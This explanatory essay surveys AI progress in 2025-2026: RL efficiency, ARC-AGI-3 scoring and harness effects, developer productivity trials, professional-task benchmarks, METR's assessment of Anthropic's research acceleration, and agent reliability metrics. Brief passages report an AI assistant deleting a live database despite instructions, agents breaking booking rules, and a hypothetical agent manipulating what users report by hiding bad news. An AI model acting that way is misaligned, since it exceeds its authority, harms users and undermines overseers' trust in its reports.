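Practice is also an inefficient way for a model to learn. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025), Ord estimates that an hour of reinforcement learning gives a model between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information than an hour of pre-training.

In pre-training, every token gives the model a chance to correct itself. In reinforcement learning, it may write tens of thousands of tokens before it receives a single reward. *Bits per sample* divides the problem into two parts:

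bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample

Longer attempts reduce the number of samples per FLOP, and a simple pass or fail carries little information. If a model passes half the time, each result carries one bit, the amount of information in the result of a fair coin toss. If it passes 1% of the time, the average result carries only 0.08 bits, because failure is very likely. An agent that writes a million tokens on each task would therefore learn at most one bit per million tokens from pass-or-fail rewards. The information per token falls further as time horizons grow and developers train agents on longer tasks.

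Ord also found, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, that a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute improved OpenAI's reasoning models about as much as a 100-fold increase in inference compute.

Another version of the essay, *How well does RL scale*, extends the comparison to pre-training. Other researchers estimate that matching the hundredfold increase in pre-training compute between successive early GPT models would take about 1,000 times more inference compute. Reinforcement learning seems to need twice as many powers of ten as inference, or a factor of a million. Ord calls this an educated guess and argues that further increases on this scale will soon be impractical.

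The shortage of information can't explain this result by itself. If reinforcement learning needed 10,000 times more compute at every scale, its curve on a logarithmic chart would begin later but rise just as steeply. The curve would be flatter only if the disadvantage grew as training continued. That could happen if models write increasingly long answers but still receive only one reward per answer.

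Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast. Khatri and colleagues' curves are reassuring in a different way, because they show that the returns are predictable, but those returns can still be poor, and the curves level off too.

Silver and Sutton's design may avoid this problem, because an agent that predicts the consequences of its actions can learn from every observation, whether or not a reward follows. For example, an agent may get no reward for a failed chemistry experiment but still learn a great deal about the chemicals. Silver and Sutton don't report how much more an agent would learn this way, so Ord's estimates remain a serious objection to training on final results alone.

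### Measuring how fast a system learns

The ARC Prize Foundation rates systems more highly when they need less experience to learn. Its co-founder François Chollet proposed in 2019 judging intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The foundation's ARC-AGI-3 benchmark applies this idea to simple video games that come without instructions.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, describes 135 games, of which 25 are public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and has at most seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or selecting a square. It has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so general knowledge helps little.

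The score depends on how many actions a player needs. Exploratory moves count, so a model that tries everything does badly even if it wins. Ten members of the public tried each game, and for each level the foundation took the median number of actions among those who completed it, choosing the higher of the middle two when necessary. The official scoring program, as *VISTA* (2026) describes it, then calculates

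level score = the smaller of 1.15 and (h/a)²

where h is the human number of actions and a is the model's. If people need 10 actions, a model that needs 20 scores 25% for the level and one that needs 100 scores 1%. (The foundation's paper prints the formula with the limit inside the square, which would allow a score of 132%, but its text gives the maximum as 115%.)

Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for one-fifteenth of the score and the last for five-fifteenths. Suppose a model matches people on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions as they do on the fourth, which earns it 0.25 for that level, and fails the fifth. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 47%. An extra limit stops very efficient play on easy levels from making up for unfinished ones.

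*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the score does not count reasoning time or computation, so a model can plan for any length of time before each move without lowering its score.

A score of 100% is also a demanding standard for people. The foundation accepted a game if at least two of the ten testers completed it, so its statement that people can solve every game doesn't mean that a typical person can. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

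### From 0.50% to 62.7% in six months

| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score on the semi-private games |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The March figure comes from a revised version of the foundation's paper. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37% at launch, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The original rules compared models with the second-best of ten people instead of the median, but the best models performed very poorly under both rules.

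The next models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Scores then jumped with Opus 5, on 24 July according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Opus 5 also completed five public games that no model had finished before.

ARC Prize reports both September results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same basic interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises long histories.

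*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) had argued that this difference matters. It explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

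Astra's score depended more on the harness than on the reasoning setting. With the adapter and reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points higher than its score with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. The adapter runs also cost less.

The result therefore describes a model and its memory together. An agent that loses its conclusions after every move can hardly learn from experience in Silver and Sutton's sense, so 99.9% is a reasonable score for the complete system. The Standard harness is better for comparing developers, because all their models work under the same conditions. ARC Prize adds that a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games with this harness.

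Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day, so the difference between them isn't progress over time. TNW notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's official 7.8% without mentioning that the harnesses differed. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a large gain.

Even the Standard scores may not be fully comparable. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested Sol through an older interface that lacked features available for Claude.

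A harness can also give a model outside help. In early tests, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with a harness that researchers had built by hand, and 0% without it. On another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. The strategy the researchers had supplied didn't transfer. By contrast, OpenAI's settings contain no advice about games, and OpenAI uses them in its ordinary products.

### Does efficient play show fast learning?

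With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model had learned how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected models to need more exploration than people even after they could finish the games. For such models, counting actions may add little information beyond the number of levels completed.

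The models also cost a lot to run, which the score leaves out. Astra needed less experience than people, but its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

Previous training might explain some of the gains. According to The Decoder, the foundation previewed an early version of the benchmark in summer 2025, so developers could have trained their models on thousands of similar games. The foundation suspects something similar happened with its earlier puzzles, because Gemini 3 correctly used the puzzles' colour code even though its instructions mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. The foundation deliberately made ARC-AGI-3's private games different from the public ones, which makes memorising answers less useful but doesn't rule out practice with the general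 format.

Another possibility is that models have become better at reading the grid. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that performance on ARC-AGI-3 depends on perception, not planning. The foundation disagrees, because Opus 4.6 could play some games well through the same interface once it had the right strategy. If perception does matter, part of the rise since March comes from reading the grid better rather than from learning faster.

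*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) adds that two players can be equally efficient without having learned the same rules. One way to test whether they have would be to change a rule halfway through a game and see how quickly each player adapts.

Other researchers have started to use the same unit. *Witness* (2026) applies it to a different set of puzzles with 20 levels each. Its human baseline comes from team members who had not seen the rules, so a score of 50% isn't equivalent to 50% on ARC-AGI-3. *Witness* also compares the model with the shortest possible solution, which doesn't depend on who took the test.

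ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most of the real world. It doesn't regard Astra as generally intelligent. The benchmark measured a real and very fast change in how models handle unfamiliar games, but with the adapter it has almost no room left to measure further progress.

### Improvement that lasts

ARC-AGI-3 measures learning within one game. In the Standard harness, a model keeps its notes until the game is over, and the score doesn't depend on whether it plays the next game better. Silver and Sutton want agents that improve over months or years.

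Astra's work in another harness, PRO-LONG, shows what accumulated learning might look like on a small scale. In a maze game, it wrote a program to find its way, then added programs for fighting and avoiding patrols, each building on earlier discoveries. But the programs were specific to that game, and an agent that improves with experience would also need to recognise what is useful elsewhere.

Testing for lasting improvement requires comparing the agent with one that has no earlier experience. A tester could give one agent a long series of jobs and let it keep its memory, and also give each job to a fresh copy of the same model. Suppose both complete 50% of the first hundred jobs. On the last hundred, the experienced agent completes 65% and the fresh copies complete 52%. Experience then accounts for 13 percentage points of the agent's 15-point gain, and the other two are probably because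 the later jobs were slightly easier.

The tester should also repeat some early jobs, because neural networks can lose old skills when they learn new ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. If the experienced agent now completes only 40% of the early jobs, it has lost old skills while gaining new ones. Sutton considers the problem "totally curable" and points to continual backprop, an algorithm on which he and Javed base their approach. Repeating the early jobs would test his claim directly.

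Such tests are slow. A test of what an agent learns in a year takes a year, and by then the developer may have replaced the model several times. Silver and Sutton observe that real-world experience takes time, as in a drug trial, and they think this naturally limits AI's ability to improve itself.

Observing agents in ordinary use would be easier but less conclusive. If a company's agent resolves more complaints in December than in January, it may have learned, but the developer may also have updated the model, or staff may have learned to give it easier cases. Without the fresh copy for comparison, nobody can tell these explanations apart.

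### Models built on human text have kept improving

Language models' progress since April 2025 casts some doubt on the claim that human data is running out. GPT-6 Astra belongs to a line of models that began with training on human text, and it is far better at unfamiliar games than anything available when Silver and Sutton wrote.

But Silver and Sutton made a narrower claim, that progress based *only* on imitating human data was slowing. Developers no longer rely on imitation alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to major investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. Silver and Sutton's supporters can cite the reinforcement learning as evidence, and their critics can cite the pre-training. Settling the matter would require training similar models with different amounts of each and comparing them, which would be extremely expensive at this scale.

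Sutton's claim in his speech that today's models can't discover knowledge for themselves is harder to defend. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved long-standing mathematical problems, including the cycle double cover conjecture. If that result holds, a system first trained on human text has found something that people had not. Sutton could reply that reinforcement learning made the result possible, but then his criticism would apply to pre-training and not to the finished models.

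The evidence so far favours combining human text with reinforcement learning. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models do well where the underlying model has enough knowledge and the answer can be checked exactly. By this account, human text supplies the knowledge, and reinforcement learning teaches the model to use it. The Decoder doubts that the method will work as well for problems without a clear right answer. Silver and Sutton expect the world to provide enough signals, such as sales, exam results and energy use, but a signal that is easy to record may not measure what the user wants.

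### When the reward is wrong

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2025 that developers can specify grounded rewards badly. For example, a health agent rewarded for more steps, longer sleep and a lower resting heart rate could push an injured user to keep walking, because none of the three measures includes the injury.

Silver and Sutton anticipate the problem and propose a second neural network that chooses and combines signals to suit the user's goal. The user reports how satisfied they are, and the network adjusts the reward. If the injured user complains, the network should give less weight to the number of steps. Silver and Sutton compare this to people revising a target when they see others gaming it, but concede that it doesn't guarantee the agent will do what people want.

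The correction works only if people notice the harm in time and report it accurately. Some harm appears only years later, and some can't be undone. An agent rewarded for a user's satisfaction may learn to influence what the user reports, for example by hiding bad news. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents with long-term goals give people fewer chances to intervene, so errors in the reward could last longer than they do in a chatbot.

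A badly chosen reward also makes any measure based on it misleading. The health agent's reward could rise every month while the user's health got worse, and a chart of the reward would look like steady learning. A tester would need evidence that doesn't count toward the agent's reward, such as an independent medical examination.

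## Evidence from real work, 2025 to 2026

Ordinary work can provide independent evidence of ability because a client or colleague decides whether the result is good enough. Some researchers measure how people's output changes when they use AI. Others give AI systems jobs that professionals have already completed and compare the results.

### Developers who were slower with AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects that averaged 1.1 million lines of code. They had worked on these projects for an average of five years.

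Each developer listed real jobs, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for each job. When they could use AI, developers mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers reported how long each job took, including time spent on any changes a reviewer asked for.

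Because the developers defined the jobs before the coin flip, they couldn't seem more productive by writing longer code or splitting one job into two. Earlier field studies found gains of 14% to 51%, but they counted lines of code or pull requests (sets of changes that a developer submits for review), which AI can increase without more work getting done.

The trial measured

effect = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

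Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. A plain comparison of averages gave a 34% slowdown, but the tasks where AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the researchers corrected for this.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. For a job that takes 100 minutes without AI, they would have expected to take 76 minutes with it and later believed they had taken 80, but the job would actually have taken 119. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, forecasting cuts of 39% and 38%. Although the developers misjudged the effect of AI, they predicted fairly well which jobs would take longest.

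Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well. Becker and colleagues treat these explanations for the slowdown as suggestive, because the sample was too small to test each one, and they warn that AI might well save time on new projects or unfamiliar code.

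A time horizon compares a model with a newcomer to the code. A model could match the newcomer and still slow down someone with five years' experience. This partly explains how the slowdown could occur even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a record time horizon in March 2025.

An automatic check of core function would also pass some work that a maintainer would send back. In preliminary tests on some of the same projects, agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the core of a job right but left out documentation or tests of the new code.

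### Why the trial became hard to repeat

In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with newer tools. It published the results in February 2026 and warned that they were unreliable (METR, 2026).

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

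Both of the later intervals include zero, so the figures alone don't establish that AI saved time. But METR thinks the true saving was probably larger than measured, because many people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back jobs they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided jobs that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the jobs that the coin flip assigned to the no-AI group.

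Suppose AI halves the time needed for 30% of jobs and cuts the time for the rest by 4%. If all the jobs take equally long without AI, the average saving is about 18%. If developers keep the first group out of the trial, the measured saving is only 4%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged people from accepting jobs without AI. Some developers ran several agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy, so they found it hard to say how long each job took.

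The problem will get worse as tools improve and fewer people agree to work without them. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks, and trials in which each person is assigned to work always with AI or always without it. This last design would stop people from choosing which jobs to submit, but even more of them might refuse to join.

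Surveys avoid this difficulty, but the first trial showed that people can badly misjudge their own speed. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, its own staff reported smaller gains from AI than any other group. METR suspects that the staff had that trial in mind.

### Two measures built from paid work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) introduced OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, which covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as writing a legal brief or preparing a spreadsheet. Other experts in the same occupation then compared a model's work with a professional's, without knowing which was which.

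The best model in the first results, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. Scores had been rising roughly linearly, and in December 2025 OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, reported a much lower figure at about the same time. The researchers collected 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as product design, architecture, animation and game development. The researchers gave each AI agent the original brief and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5% of projects.

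Both tests compare AI with a professional's finished work, so a stricter standard is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Task length explains some of it. A GDPval task takes an expert about seven hours on average, while the freelance projects took a mean of about 29 hours and a median of 11.5. Under Ord's half-life model, an AI that matches professionals on 48% of seven-hour tasks would match them on about 30% of 11.5-hour projects, which is still 12 times Manus's score.

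The kind of work probably matters more. Most GDPval tasks require a document, spreadsheet or set of slides, which models can produce by writing text and code. Many freelance projects require a video, a 3D model or a playable game. To check such work, an agent has to watch the video or play the game, and in 2025 agents were poor at this. A project may also need several files that fit together, so one missing or damaged file can make the rest useless.

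GDPval also leaves out the work of finding out what the client wants, which someone in an office often has to do. Its tasks state what the professional should produce and supply the material. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better when they received more context, so scores would probably fall if models had to find it themselves.

Small differences in GDPval scores should also be treated with caution, because two experts who judged the same pair of results agreed only 71% of the time. The Remote Labor Index can miss progress, because an agent could improve a great deal before any of its work became acceptable. Its scores are also so close to zero that one extra project, worth 0.4 percentage points, is a large relative change. GDPval was therefore the better measure of progress in 2025, but the Remote Labor Index better showed how many whole projects a client could hand over.

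### More code, but few extra releases

Neither benchmark measures what happens when an organisation uses AI's work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company with 802 developers after it set a target of doubling output with AI. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, and AI wrote about 90% of them. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

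The company coped by having people review a smaller share of pull requests. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by automated AI rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were later 310. The review rates imply that the number without human review rose from 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase.

Pull requests written by AI were as likely to be merged as others, even though they were larger. They also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval. Measured by the number of pull requests, the company's output tripled, but part of that increase came from relaxing a check that had previously limited it.

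The gap is wider when researchers also measure software releases and downloads. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

Simple arithmetic shows how such large gains can shrink. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the work behind a release, and testing, review and decisions about what to build take the other 64%. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, the total work falls to

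0.64 + 0.36/2.8 ≈ 0.77

of what it was. The team can then release about 1.3 times as much software, a gain of 30%. Even if coding took no time at all, the gain would be only 56%. The shares in this example are invented, but the limit applies to any process in which AI speeds up one stage and leaves the others unchanged.

Review can also slow down as the volume of code grows, which reduces the gain further. And AI can help a developer publish an app sooner without making more people want to use it.

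Anthropic reported that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR in July, argued that under standard economic assumptions the figure still implies that coding agents more than double what an individual researcher can achieve.

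### Is AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether such gains have made the company's models improve faster. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

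The main measure is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines benchmark scores. METR compared how fast Anthropic's best scores on it rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable analytical choices gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier rate, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate what its models could do, which would make the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Overall, METR thinks the rate is around twice the earlier one, but it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

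The estimate also depends partly on models that outsiders can't test. The system card that Anthropic published with Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR reached a higher number because it included newer, unreleased models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, a simple reading is that it would have risen by only about a fifth without AI. But METR says the 80% estimate is very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

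Chan and Huamani also caution in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the acceleration may apply only to well-specified tasks that software can grade. The study looks at AI in real use but still measures the results with benchmarks. Anthropic's researchers may be raising benchmark scores twice as fast without the models improving twice as fast at messier work.

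Anthropic's staff reported far larger effects. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, users of the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considers these polls very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and faster individuals don't speed up the company by the same amount if experiments take as long as before.

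METR (2026) had made a similar criticism in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report. METR concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its wording and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

### What the public can check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was free to say that evidence had been removed and which conclusions depended on it. METR also acknowledges that much of that evidence has more than one plausible interpretation.

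Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

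Anthropic's earlier public statements were more cautious than METR's. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In September it still found no sustained doubling. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speedup of at least 1.5.

These statements are closer to METR's finding than they seem. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the August report had a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research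 group says* (KSL) adds that METR thought the public version understated the acceleration overall.

METR's interval is too wide to show whether the true figure is 1.8 or 2.2. The data better support the weaker claim that Anthropic's models have been improving faster on benchmarks since late 2025. Readers can examine the published part of that evidence but have to rely on METR's judgement for how much of the change AI caused.

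### Separating the model from the firm

Evidence from real work also arrives late. METR published its first trial in July 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 the next month. The follow-up began that August, but METR didn't report on it until February 2026. A benchmark can produce a score on the day a model comes out, while a company needs months to adopt the model, complete projects with it and find out whether customers want the results.

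A company may also change between measurements. At the company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, management set the target for using AI and later allowed some code changes with only automated approval. Another company could give its developers the same model, require human review of every change and record a much smaller rise in output. The difference would come from the companies' rules, but a reader who saw only the totals might credit it to better AI.

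A company could isolate the effect of the model by keeping its procedures fixed and randomly assigning teams to an old model or a new one. If the teams with the new model completed more accepted work, the model would be the likely cause. But the experiment would miss any gain that appears only after a company reorganises its work, for instance by moving people from writing code to reviewing it.

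## The reliability of AI agents, 2026

Most agent benchmarks report only the share of tasks that an agent completes. Two agents with the same score can still be very different to work with. Suppose two agents both average 80% on a set of ten tasks. One, the steady agent, always solves the same eight tasks and fails the remaining two, while the other, the variable agent, has an 80% chance of solving each of the ten.

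Two agents with the same average success rate can differ in how consistently they complete each task. Researchers measure this with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. An agent that always succeeds on eight of ten tasks and always fails the other two has a pass^5 of 80%. If an agent instead has an 80% chance of success on every attempt at each task, its pass^5 is 0.8^5, or about 33%.

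A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and it ranks the two agents in the opposite order. The steady agent's pass@5 is still 80%, but the variable agent's is 99.97%. Pass@5 suits a programmer who can run five versions of a program and keep one that works. An airline whose agent handles refunds needs pass^5, because every customer should get the right answer.

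The steady agent is also easier to manage. Once the airline knows which two kinds of request the agent fails, it can send those to a person.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposed twelve metrics that describe how agents fail as well as how often. The Princeton University team released a first version in February and presented an expanded one at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The paper cites failures such as one at Replit, a coding platform whose AI assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to. In a success rate, that deletion and a wrongly formatted answer each count as one failure.

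### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues took their four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long taken reliability to mean more than good performance on average.

| Dimension | Question | What the metrics compare |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing each time? | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, resources used |
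| Robustness | Does it cope with small changes? | Accuracy with tool faults, altered data formats, rephrased instructions |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it will fail? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
| Safety | How much harm do its failures do? | Rule violations, severity of violations |

To measure the consistency of outcomes, the researchers run each task several times and calculate

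outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. The result is 1 if every run has the same outcome and 0 if half of them succeed. They then average over the tasks. The steady agent scores 1 and the variable agent, at its true success rate, scores 0.36. An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, because the metric ignores whether the repeated outcome is a good one.

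Two further metrics compare the actions an agent takes in different runs, one by how often it uses each type of action and the other by their order. These metrics matter to an auditor who has to check how the agent reached its result. The last consistency metric compares the resources each run uses, such as money and time. If the standard deviation is half the average, the score is 0.61.

The robustness score is an agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 68% when someone rewords its instructions scores 0.85.

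Measures of predictability use the confidence that an agent reports. Calibration is how closely this confidence matches the agent's actual success rate, so a well-calibrated agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

An agent can be well calibrated and still discriminate badly, meaning that its confidence does little to separate its successes from its failures. Suppose an agent completes 90 of 100 jobs and staff have time to check ten. If it reports 90% confidence on every job, it is perfectly calibrated, but staff have to choose which jobs to check at random and will catch one failure on average. They would catch all ten if the agent gave the failures its lowest confidence.

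The Brier score covers both properties. It is based on the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. The researchers subtract this average from 1 so that a higher score is better.

The safety score is 1 minus the product of two numbers, the share of tasks on which the agent breaks a rule and the average severity of the violations. Each violation has a severity weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that breaks rules on 4% of tasks, with an average weight of 0.5, scores 0.98. A violation counts even if the task succeeds, as when an airline's AI agent changes a booking for the right customer without first checking the customer's identity.

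### Can the metrics be independent of accuracy?

The metrics are meant to change only when the nature of an agent's failures changes. The robustness metric therefore compares an agent's performance with its own normal accuracy, and the severity metric covers only tasks on which the agent broke a rule.

The separation of reliability from accuracy is incomplete, especially for predictability, where only the Brier score counts towards the total. An agent that always claims complete certainty gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy. An agent that always reports its true average success rate scores 0.75 if that rate is 50% and 0.91 if it is 90%. In both cases the score rises with accuracy, even though the agent is no better at recognising its failures.

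Outcome consistency can also rise or fall as accuracy improves. If an agent's success rate on every task rises from 80% to 95%, its consistency rises from 0.36 to 0.81, but if the rate rises from 20% to 50%, consistency falls from 0.36 to 0. An agent that is starting to succeed at a hard task can therefore look less reliable than one that always fails it.

### How the researchers tested the agents

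The February version covered 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over 18 months. The ICML version covers 15 models released over 24 months.

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to a customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. An earlier study had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so they used only the other 26.

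Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and the researchers set it to zero where they could. The outputs could still vary because of small rounding differences in the computers that ran the models.

The researchers then tested the agents on five rewordings of each task, written by GPT-4o. They also made tools fail with a probability of 20% or return data in a different format. After each attempt, the agent rated its confidence that it had succeeded. A language model checked the records for broken rules, such as a wrong charge or an unauthorised change to a booking.

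### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

In February, the researchers found that accuracy had improved substantially over 18 months, but reliability only modestly. The ICML version, which covers 24 months, reaches the same conclusion. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, perhaps because agents can fail in more ways on GAIA's open-ended tasks. The three companies' models had similar results.

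Calibration improved most clearly. Kirgis, one of the paper's co-authors, wrote in March that earlier models had been overconfident at every level, whereas GPT-5.4 and the newest Claude models tended to be underconfident. GPT-5.4 reported 25% confidence on tasks where it succeeded about 75% of the time. He suspects OpenAI overcorrected.

Discrimination, or how well a model's confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The newest models' confidence scores may therefore give a fair estimate of how often they fail without showing which answers to check.

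Consistency remained weak. Agents usually chose similar types of action from run to run but took them in a different order, and their costs were hard to predict, especially on GAIA's harder tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. The result may also be partly due to small models failing the same tasks every time, which counts as consistency.

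Most agents handled failing tools and altered data formats well but did worse when the instructions were reworded. This matters in practice because customers phrase the same request differently.

The newest models also broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violations, and serious violations were rare. In a separate simulation, Kirgis had a model pose as a customer and try to talk agents into making exceptions to company policy. The simulated customer failed every time against the four most recent models.

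### A corrected formula

The researchers later found a mistake in the February version's formula for outcome consistency. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public dashboard of the results, the old formula gave a task zero unless all five runs had the same outcome. Four successes in five attempts therefore scored zero, the same as an even split, whereas the corrected formula gives 0.36.

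*New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the February version, reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%. Because of the mistake, those figures are just the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. With the new formula, the dashboard's scores range from 0.55 to 0.87.

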